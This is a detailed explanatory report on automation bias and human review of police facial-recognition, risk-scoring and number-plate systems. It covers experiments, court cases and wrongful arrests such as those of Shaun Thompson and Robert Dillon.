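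Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, repeated the test with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrities' faces. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs. One group saw no labels. The others saw the labels "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from a person and were right half the time. Without labels, volunteers mistook two different people for the same person in 19 percent of cases. This rose to 25 percent when the label read "same person" and fell to 17 percent when it read "different people".

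A label might have this effect because it distracts people from the faces, so that they see less. Or they might see just as much but demand less resemblance before they answer "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, can tell these apart. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they also call "same". The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Then:

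- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart;
- the criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures how much resemblance they demand.

With no label, the hit rate (H) was 0.70 and the false-alarm rate (F) was 0.19, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 0.16. Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, and the margins of error overlapped. The criterion differed clearly, at 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" one. The volunteers apparently told faces apart about as well as before, but needed less evidence to call a match when the label said "same". If police reviewers behave the same way, telling them to look harder may not help much.

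On average, a label moved ratings by a modest 0.4 of a step on the seven-step scale. The full step mentioned in the paper's summary applies only near the middle of the scale. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the effect grows when faces are harder to judge, for instance when they are partly covered.

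The volunteers in Maryland followed a human's label as readily as a computer's, although more had said beforehand that they distrusted people to identify faces than distrusted computers to do so. This suggests that "automation bias" is partly a tendency to follow any earlier answer, whoever or whatever gave it. A detective may therefore defer to Hale as Hale defers to the software.

### When people do worse than the software

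People also reject good advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online volunteers first judged 78 pairs of faces themselves. They then saw the answers of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but they would have scored 92.3 percent by copying the system every time.

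Volunteers corrected 1,513 of their mistakes after seeing a right answer from the system, only about half of the mistakes it could have helped them correct. They also abandoned 138 right answers after the system showed them a wrong one. They were most likely to do this when they had been guessing (33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they had felt certain).

The volunteers saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, and they changed their answers more often when they had less time. The researchers found no clear evidence that time pressure made the volunteers accept more of the system's errors, but they could easily have missed such an effect because each condition included only two errors.

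*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes an ideal pairing in which the person corrects the software's errors and defers to it when their own answer is wrong, so the two together do better than either could alone. The few studies of people working with face-matching software have found nothing close to that.

These tests don't show that police should drop the reviewer and act on the software's answer alone. In the tests, the software answers "same" or "different", and the researchers choose how often each is true. In a police search, the right person is often missing from the database, and a force that always accepted the top candidate would then pick the wrong person.

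### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Students with no stake in the outcome may defer to a label because they have nothing else to go on, but police officers have experience and opinions to draw on. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues tested a sample of Dutch officers on a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They varied whether the system's recommendation matched the officer's intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched what they already thought, and were less inclined to follow the others.

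The interviews in a smaller study fit this. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch officers to choose where to send a patrol, then showed them an AI system's recommendation and let them change their choice. Half wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and looked at the recommendation afterwards.

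This is partly reassuring, because an officer with good judgement can resist bad advice. But an officer with a wrong hunch will welcome software that makes the same mistake, and may treat its output as confirmation. The officer and the software can easily share an error. If officers have arrested a young man many times, the arrests shape both their opinion of him and his risk score, so the score adds little independent evidence.

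Officials may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a minority. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) with decisions about teachers' contracts in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other information. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants followed a negative prediction more often when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

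The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal in which Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from minorities, of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may also be weaker among officials than in the general public, and a single experiment can't separate the two explanations.

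These results are consistent with automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, while the experiments with face labels tested whether people follow wrong advice at all. Both sets of results can be true, because people can be swayed by advice without caring much where it comes from. Officers probably defer most when they have no view of their own. Reid had never heard of Daniel Marsh before Hale sent her his name, so she had no hunch to make her doubt the match.

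An oversight board can look for selective adherence in a force's records. If officers lower 20 of every 100 high-risk grades for white suspects but only 8 of every 100 for Black suspects with similar files, they are following the advice selectively, even if the tool treats both groups alike. The agreement rate for the whole force would not show this difference.

### What judges in Dane County did with a risk score

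All these experiments used hypothetical decisions. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested risk scores in real cases. In each case, a judge had to decide whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on a person's age and criminal record. It gives separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and flags a risk of violence. Staff calculated the scores in every case, but the judge saw them only in a randomly chosen half.

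In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed about 1,900 of the cases. Showing the judge the scores had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what people did after their release. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but Imai and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive. In a later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate, the opposite of the result with faces.

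The effect was probably small partly because the judge already had much of the information behind the score, including the criminal record. Changes in opposite directions may also have partly cancelled out in the average, as the tentative results for men and women suggest.

The trial is good evidence that a score does not automatically determine a decision, but it only partly applies to police. A bail judge hears from a prosecutor and usually a defence lawyer, either of whom can openly dispute the score, while an officer at a police station at night has nobody arguing the other side. The judge was also free to set the score aside, whereas officers must apply the protection measures that come with a VioGén grade. The trial has little relevance to face matches, which concern who committed a past crime and often give police a name they did not have before.

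### Which remedies have worked in tests

The simplest remedy is a warning. The EU's AI Act does something similar by requiring the makers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this puts the duty on the maker, although the bias comes partly from how the organisation using the system sets up the work. Experiments also give little reason to expect awareness to help much. Fysh and Bindemann told students that some labels were wrong and to ignore them all, but wrong labels still lowered their scores by eight or nine points.

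**Judging before seeing the output.** Ujué Agudo, the researcher who suggested this method for VioGén, ran the most direct test of it with her colleagues. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), volunteers judged defendants in invented criminal cases and saw an AI system's verdict either before or after giving their own. Wrong AI verdicts reduced accuracy more when volunteers saw them before judging. The volunteers in the experiment by Hua and colleagues all judged first and still gave up right answers, so the method reduces over-reliance but doesn't end it. That experiment had no group that saw the system's answer at the start, so it can't show how much judging first helped.

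An officer can easily grade a risk before seeing the tool's result. This is harder with face searches, because there is nobody to compare until the software has produced a list. But the reviewer can write down the distinctive features of the probe image before looking at the candidates. Forensic scientists call this linear sequential unmasking. It stops reviewers from finding a feature in a blurred still only because they have just seen it in a custody photograph.

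Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and shuffling the list of candidates, but their experiment showed only that scores affect people's ratings, and it had no group without scores. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, people who saw no label made fewer false matches than people who saw the label "same person". Those labels were no more accurate than chance, however, so hiding them removed no useful information. Hiding real scores would remove some. Shuffling the list would too, because in the National Physical Laboratory's test the right person came first in almost every search where that person was in the database.

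A sensible compromise is to hide the score and rank until the reviewer has recorded an answer, then reveal them and log any change. An auditor could use the log to see how often reviewers changed their answers after seeing the score. Researchers have achieved the best results by keeping the reviewer's judgement separate from the machine's and combining the two with a formula. This works better than either judgement alone, but police would need software that supports it.

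A second reviewer catches more mistakes if they don't know the first one's answer. Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts one lookalike in five. If a second reviewer works independently and has the same error rate, only one lookalike in 25 gets past both. If the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and goes along with four out of five of these mistakes, about one in six gets through. The real benefit of independence is smaller than this, because a strong resemblance can fool both reviewers. Even so, the EU's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches is much more effective if they work separately.

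In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 online volunteers watched short videos made to look like security footage and then decided whether a face belonged to the person they had seen. Before some of the decisions, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional memory for faces, had already declared a match or ruled one out. This influenced their answers, and those who were better with faces were no less affected. Only one volunteer scored at the level of a super-recogniser, so the study can't show whether real super-recognisers would resist this influence. The study supports hiding the first answer from the second reviewer, but neither it nor the others here measured how many wrong matches a blind second review would catch.

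**Trained and selected staff.** The specialist examiners in the Australian test were 21 points more accurate than ordinary passport officers, the largest improvement in any of these studies. They were still wrong on three lists in ten. The test doesn't show whether their skill came from training, natural ability or years of feedback from colleagues. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies in which training face reviewers brought no overall improvement. Many police users have had no training. According to a US government audit cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face searches had completed formal training.

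Selecting people who are good at recognising faces looks more promising, because this ability varies widely and the differences last. But a force has to test those people more than once. In one study, only three of 30 police officers whom earlier screening had identified as super-recognisers did consistently better on three hard tests. Being good at recognising faces also protects people only from their own mistakes, and may not stop them from following somebody else's.

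Explaining the machine's recommendations is the only remedy here that researchers have tested for its effect on how serving police officers use advice, and it failed. Selten and colleagues found that explanations did not change how far Dutch officers trusted the recommendations. Mehrotra and colleagues tried text, pictures and both together on their retired officers and on 180 online volunteers. No version helped either group to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. The retired officers who got both text and pictures reported more trust in the system but did not make better decisions. With only 12 officers across four groups, that difference in trust could be chance. The researchers also had to invent the "correct" places for a patrol, since nobody can know them in real life.

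Twelve of the online volunteers said they simply accepted the system's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. A supervisor should therefore not treat the software's written reasons as proof that an officer has thought about them.

A force could add faces to its candidate lists that cannot be right, such as that of a similar-looking man who died before the crime. Stewart and Kukucka propose this for face searches, while White and colleagues suggest inserting known correct matches to see how many of them reviewers miss. None of these studies tested either method on working police reviewers, so the effect on their behaviour is unknown. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays.

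Even if planted faces did not make reviewers more careful, they would let a force measure how careful its reviewers are, because the force knows the right answer for every planted face and may never learn it for an ordinary match. If reviewers accept 30 of 200 planted faces in a year, the true rate at which they accept such lookalikes is probably between 10 and 20 percent. The planted faces have to resemble the probe image as closely as real candidates do, or the test will be too easy. The system also has to reveal that a face was planted as soon as the reviewer has answered, before the name can reach an officer who might make an arrest.

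## Stopping someone in the street on a live alert

A live alert leaves little time for the careful review that works best in experiments. Officers can still correct a mistake when they stop the person, who can give their name and may be able to prove it. But this only works if the officers are willing to believe the alert was wrong.

### From the alert to the approach

Suppose Leon Carter walks past a police camera in Croydon at lunchtime. He looks like a man on the watchlist who failed to appear in court on a burglary charge. The people and timings are invented, but the steps follow published police policies.

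Within about a second, the software compares Carter's face with the watchlist and raises an alert. An operator in a van sees the live picture next to the wanted man's custody photograph. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) requires whoever reviews an alert to consider the system's performance and the conditions on site, and to record the decision in the software.

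After ten seconds the operator decides the match is credible and radios Carter's position and clothing to officers further along the street. Half a minute after the alert, Constable Priya Shah catches up with him outside a bakery. She tells him about the alert and asks his name. He shows her his driving licence, and she looks up the wanted man's record, which mentions a scar that Carter doesn't have. She lets him go. If her checks had confirmed the match, she would have arrested him on the court's warrant.

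A document published by the UK Parliament separates three successive decisions: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to approach the person, and what to do after that. Under the Metropolitan Police's policy, which the High Court quotes, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop. An alert alone is not enough for an arrest, a search or detention. If someone is uncooperative and an officer honestly believes there is no time to check first, the officer must check as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards.

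But the same policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person once they have reviewed the match. In practice, then, stopping Carter is the default, and an officer needs a reason to leave him alone.

### What an officer can require

The London Assembly member Garbett (2026) points out in *Live Facial Recognition in London* that no statute specifically authorises live facial recognition. Officers responding to an alert therefore rely on their ordinary powers. In England and Wales they can ask anyone a question, but the High Court held in *Rice v Connolly* (1966) that people have no general duty to answer. People also don't have to carry identity papers. According to the College of Policing, officers normally can't make people uncover their faces just because they are passing a camera.

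What Shah can require of Carter depends on her grounds:

| What the officer has | What the officer can require |
|---|---|
| An alert and no other grounds | Nothing; the person can decline to answer and walk away |
| Reasonable suspicion of an offence, and a name that is unknown or doubtful | Fingerprints on the spot |
| Reasonable suspicion that the person is carrying stolen or prohibited articles | That the person stays for a search |
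| A warrant for this person, or reasonable suspicion of an offence and a need to arrest | That the person goes into custody |

The first row reflects police policy, which may be stricter than the law. A court might accept that a close match to a wanted person, checked by eye, gave an officer reasonable grounds. An arrest may therefore be lawful even if the officer ignored the policy.

The stop should end once the officer no longer has good reason to think the person is the one on the list, or confirms the match but finds no reason to take action. In Victoria in May 2026, officers briefly questioned a man after an alert and let him go. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded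 15 alerts, all correct, and took no action on 12.

Anyone who wants to challenge a wrong stop has little time, because the College tells forces to delete the data from false alerts as soon as possible, and within 31 days at most. If a lawyer writes to the force six weeks after the stop, the two pictures may no longer exist.

### What observers saw in the London trials

The most detailed evidence on how officers handle alerts is old. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019, and researchers from the University of Essex watched the last six from the control room and the street. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, counted 42 alerts that officers had a chance to act on. Officers judged 26 of the alerts credible but lost four of the people they were looking for in the crowd.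 They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that eight were the right person and 14 were not.

Officers rejected the remaining 16 alerts, but only after accepting all of the first seven, six of which were wrong. At two early briefings, officers heard that they must not rely on an alert alone, but also that the system was "100% effective" or "very accurate".

Even after officers began rejecting matches, they tended to intervene when in doubt. During the last trial, in Romford, the approach was to stop the person if the officers in the van disagreed about a match. Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing the match, and those colleagues tried to stop the person every time.

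Handheld devices made this worse. They were meant to let officers on the street check each match a second time, but the alerts reached them at the same moment as the officers in the van. In the last trial, street officers decided to stop someone at least five times. Two of these people were on the watchlist. The other three were not, and the control room had rejected their matches. One of those three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street.

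Officers also ran into practical problems. Near Leicester Square before Christmas, the camera had captured only a man's face, so officers had to search the crowd for a blond man in his twenties. On another occasion, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer ran after a man before his colleagues could study the match, which turned out to be incorrect. Placing officers further from the camera gives the operator more time to think, but makes it easier to lose the person.

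A wrong match could still end in an arrest. In Soho, officers stopped a man who was not the person on the watchlist, but a fingerprint check showed that he was wanted for something else. Correct matches could also be useless if the watchlist was out of date. In Romford, officers stopped a man who had already been through the courts and was no longer wanted. He triggered another alert when he walked past again that afternoon, but this time officers left him alone.

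The force attacked the findings, as the journalist Tony Thompson reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), although it had earlier chosen not to respond to a draft. The headline figure is based on eight correct matches out of 42 alerts, or 19 percent, but the other 81 percent includes matches that officers rejected or could not check. Of the people officers stopped, 64 percent were the wrong person.

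### How practice has changed

These figures don't describe current deployments. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, which the force had raised to 0.6 by January 2020. It has used 0.64 since late July 2024. In the Soho and Romford trials, for which Fussey and Murray list every score, a threshold of 0.64 would have left only three people to check, all correctly matched, but would have missed five of the eight people whom officers correctly identified. The software has changed since the trials, so a threshold of 0.64 may be more or less strict today.

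In January 2022, a Metropolitan Police deployment at Oxford Circus produced 11 alerts. The force said one was false, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*. Officers stopped seven people and arrested four. False alerts are now a tiny share of the total, and written policy sets out who reviews a match, who approaches the person and who commands the operation.

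It is less clear that officers have become better at rejecting false alerts. The High Court judgment records 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. In the other eight, the human check did not prevent a stop. Twelve cases are too few to show much about how officers usually perform, but they suggest that the higher threshold has done more than human review to protect passers-by.

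The workload has also grown. One trial in Stratford produced a single alert in ten hours. On 31 August 2026, during the Notting Hill Carnival, cameras on Kensington Park Road produced 43 in under eight and a half hours, or about one every 12 minutes. A supervisor should check that enough officers are available to review each alert before the next one arrives.

### Shaun Thompson and the burden of proof

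On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with a group that works to keep young people out of violence. The facial-recognition system had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail and was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

According to the High Court, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after looking at his brother's police record and a copy of Thompson's passport photograph on his phone.

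English law lets officers take fingerprints in the street without consent only if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and can't readily establish the person's name or trust the one given. The officers' doubts about the match weakened their grounds for demanding fingerprints, yet Thompson's refusal made his position worse. He had to disprove an accusation that the officers themselves found unconvincing, and he could do so partly because he happened to have a picture of his passport with him.

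A stricter threshold might not have prevented the stop, because brothers can look very alike. When police compiled the watchlist, they could have used the wanted man's entry to warn officers that he had a brother who resembled him, and listed a feature that distinguished the two.

Thompson settled his claim over the stop for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether the officers had acted lawfully. His later challenge to the force's new policy failed.

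### When a private company raises the alert

Police also act on matches from systems they do not run. In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, detained a truck driver named Jason Killinger because facial recognition matched him to a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested him for trespassing, and Killinger later sued the officer. According to the lawsuit, Killinger showed identification in his own name, but the officer trusted the casino's supposed "100 percent" match and suspected the documents were false. Killinger spent hours in custody before a fingerprint check at the jail established who he was.

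Nevada law requires people whom police lawfully stop on suspicion to give their names, and the US Supreme Court upheld that duty in *Hiibel* (2004). Killinger says he complied and that it did not help him. If an officer treats valid papers as a sign of fraud, an innocent person has no way to end the stop.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly. The 100 people flagged by mistake all show genuine identity papers in their own names. Of the other 900, 1%, or nine people, show convincing false papers. That makes 109 people whose papers contradict the match, and 100 of them were flagged by mistake, so the officer should usually believe the papers.

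If 994 of the 1,000 matches were correct, about ten people would show false papers and only six would be innocent. The papers alone would not establish who someone was, but the officer could check them against the licensing authority's records before making an arrest. The officer can't tell from a casino's claim of a "100 percent" match which of these situations applies.

In Britain, midwife Rennea Nelson was wrongly arrested when she was six months pregnant. Big Brother Watch's *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* (2026) reports that a B&M shop in Essex had falsely accused her of shoplifting after using live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology. Its brief account refers to a Daily Mail report and gives no details of what the officers checked before the arrest.

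An alert from a private watchlist can be wrong even if the software recognises the right face. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave. Someone had put her on a watchlist run by the security company Facewatch for allegedly stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. The police did not arrest her, but an officer called to either shop could easily have mistaken the alert for evidence of theft.

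The College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition does not cover systems run by private companies or the sharing of police data with them, but the ordinary law of arrest still applies. An officer called to a shop should ask what the person is supposed to have done, when it happened and who saw it, and should watch the footage of the original incident. If the shop can show only that the person is on its list, the officer has little evidence to act on. In England, entering a shop after being banned is normally a civil matter, so that alone gives police no power of arrest.

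### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they have already stopped. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a name and other details, which may include immigration status. This is operator-initiated facial recognition, and because the match comes after the stop, it can't justify the stop. In *Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court required border patrol officers to have reasonable suspicion before stopping a car to question its occupants about their immigration status.

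The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. It later published an internal Department of Homeland Security document stating that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

The most serious claim about the app comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In October 2025 he said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. This is a second-hand account of a briefing. If officers follow such a rule, citizens may not be able to end a stop by proving their citizenship.

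The department describes Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches a limited set of immigration records. This description does not cover what an officer should do when the app's result conflicts with a birth certificate. A high threshold can reduce false matches, but the immigration record attached to a face may still be wrong. For example, a naturalized citizen may still have an old record as a foreign national.

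In a court case about immigration arrests in Oregon, an agent testified about scanning a woman twice, and 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had returned two different names, both wrong. A federal judge later restricted immigration arrests without a warrant in Oregon, but the order did not decide whether the app was lawful. Illinois and Chicago challenged the app more directly in a lawsuit filed in January 2026. They allege that officers have used it in the field more than 100,000 times and that the department has no authority to scan people this way.

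### Number plates

Number-plate readers raise alerts in much the same way as live facial recognition, but an officer can check a plate alert far more reliably. The officer only has to compare the characters on the plate with those in the alert, while people often misjudge whether two faces match. The record of a stolen vehicle usually also gives its make, model and colour, which the officer can compare with the car ahead.

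One night in March 2009, an automatic plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The misread number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The picture was too dark and blurred for the officers in the camera car to read the plate, so they radioed the alert to colleagues. Sergeant Ja Han Kim followed Green's car and stopped behind it at a red light, but did not compare the plate with the number in the alert. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her.

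In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the city argued that Kim, the officer who made the stop, could assume that the officers in the camera car had checked the plate. A federal appeals court overturned a lower court's decision for the police and ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful. The court noted that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself create reasonable suspicion. San Francisco later settled for $495,000.

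A plate reader can also read every character correctly and still lead police to the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam in her SUV with four girls aged 6 to 17. Her plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's plate from Montana. Officers drew their guns, made the girls lie face down in a car park and handcuffed two of them. A glance at the state on the plate or the vehicle type in the alert would have exposed the mistake. In 2024, the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

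Police have made similar mistakes since. In 2023, officers in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a plate reader got the last digit of their license plate wrong. In 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch because of a misread plate, and a police dog bit him during the stop. Misreads can be common. Jason Potts, then a police officer in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 that 37 percent of the alerts from his department's fixed readers were misreads.

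Checking a license plate alert before a stop takes a few seconds and needs no new equipment. The officer reads the plate aloud, including the state, and the dispatcher reads back the number and description of the wanted vehicle. If anything differs, the officer waits until someone can explain why. Thieves sometimes move plates between cars, so a stolen plate on the wrong car may be a reason to stop it, but the officer must first read the plate to confirm that it is the stolen one.

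British police have less need for the alert to legally justify a stop, because a uniformed officer can stop any vehicle on the road without suspicion. They still need grounds to search the car or arrest the driver.

A correct plate match doesn't show who is driving, but the US Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) that an officer who knew a truck's owner had a revoked licence could assume the owner was driving and stop the truck. The court added that suspicion might disappear if, for example, the officer knows the owner is a man in his sixties but sees a woman in her twenties driving.

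## Going from a facial-recognition lead to an arrest

When police stop someone after a live alert, that person can dispute the match with the officer on the spot. After a retrospective search, the person named often doesn't know about the match until officers arrive to arrest them. The investigator therefore has to find out before the arrest whether the match is wrong, and usually has time to.

### The order of work

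An investigator who receives a candidate should first check the image, then look for evidence that rules the person out, and then for evidence that links the person to the crime. If the evidence still supports an arrest, the warrant application should disclose the facial-recognition search.

Police first need to check that the image shows the offender. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). A bank investigator had sent them a clip of the wrong customer, and the software correctly identified him as Vernau, who had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. He spent three days in jail, although checking the time of the transaction would have exposed the mistake.

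Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a similar error in Florida. A sex offender on a dating app sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. Police ran a face search on the photographs and arrested the man in them. The mistake cost the arrested man $45,000, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

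The investigator should also get the original video file and ask who ran the search, how many candidates it returned and where this one ranked. Police in Maryland did not know who had run the search when they obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A bank investigator had sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Police in one county heard that the name came from facial recognition, while police in two others heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has taken up her case.

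Investigators should look for evidence that rules the candidate out before they build a case. A single solid fact, such as a record showing that the person was at work, can end the inquiry with little work. An investigator who has already collected supporting evidence may be tempted to explain such a fact away. Work records, phone locations, height, tattoos and scars are worth checking, and most of these checks don't alert a guilty suspect.

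Evidence of where a suspect was disappears with time. Police in St Louis first approached Christopher Gatlin eight months after the assault they suspected him of. He thought he had been at home with his family that day, but by then he could not prove it.

An investigator can check whether evidence is independent of the match by asking whether it would also have implicated a different lookalike, had the software returned one. A payment card in the candidate's name is independent because it would not have pointed to the other person. The detective's own view that the faces match may not be, since the detective might well have thought the other person matched too.

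The warrant application should state that a face search produced the name, how good the image was, and any evidence that points away from that person. A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant normally hears only from the police. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a warrant is invalid if an officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement and the rest of the application does not show probable cause. Lower courts apply a similar test to omissions. They add the missing facts and ask whether the application would still have shown probable cause.

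### How police came to arrest Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, a 52-year-old commercial crabber, is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, its police officer Scott O'Connell, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, and the sheriff. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) details his side of the case. Its claims are allegations, although it quotes police records for some of them.

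Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer viewed the security footage and took two pictures with his phone, apparently of the screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. O'Connell took over the case about a week later and sent pictures of the suspect to neighbouring agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe these were the phone pictures, although O'Connell had the footage.

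A photograph of a screen loses detail and adds glare. According to federal forensic guidance quoted in the complaint, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and the lower figure is enough only in ideal conditions. The complaint claims that the image in Dillon's case fell below this standard but gives no pixel count, so readers can't check the claim.

Walters ran the pictures through a face search and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon's lawyers believe Walters sent no warning that this was only a lead and did not mention the other candidates or their scores, and nothing suggests that O'Connell asked for this information.

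**Evidence against the match.** O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

O'Connell also knew that the restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. In January he requested records from number plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

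Dillon's denial is weak evidence, since a guilty man would probably have denied the crime too. The plate result does not prove that he stayed at home, because he could have avoided the readers or used another car. The distance is much stronger evidence when combined with the manager's description, since hardly anyone is a regular at a restaurant five hours from home. The scar could have settled the question if the image was clear enough to show it, and an image too poor to show a long scar was also a poor basis for a match.

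**Corroboration.** The suspect collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app. The restaurant's records might have contained his phone number or payment details, and older footage might have shown the regular customer's face more clearly. According to the complaint, O'Connell apparently requested neither the records nor the footage.

He arranged a photo line-up instead. On 10 January 2024, a colleague showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

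The manager said she had seen the man several times before, so she might have known his face well. That weakens the objection from Dillon's lawyers that she was busy and did not see the crime. But if O'Connell trusted her memory, he also had to explain how a man from Fort Myers could have been her regular customer.

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for a warrant. He disclosed the face search, including the figure of 93 percent, but left out the plate results, the phone call, the distance, the manager's description of a regular customer and the poor quality of the image. He also wrote that the manager had picked the same man as the face search, which made the two results look independent.

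A judge signed the warrant the next day. On 26 August, a sheriff's deputy from Dillon's county arrested him at home in front of his wife. When they protested that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, the deputy told them it was not his county's investigation. Dillon spent the night in custody. He got out by paying $1,500 in borrowed money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, but its dates don't support this.) In December, Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal.

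### What the agencies replied

The Jacksonville Beach police answered that all warrant requests go to the local prosecutor, the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. But if the complaint is right, the prosecutor and the judge did not have the evidence that pointed away from Dillon.

Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters said that if an officer came to him with only a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". That is the right rule for an arrest, but a sergeant in his own office reported the 93 percent match. Both Jacksonville agencies declined to discuss the lawsuit with Good Morning America.

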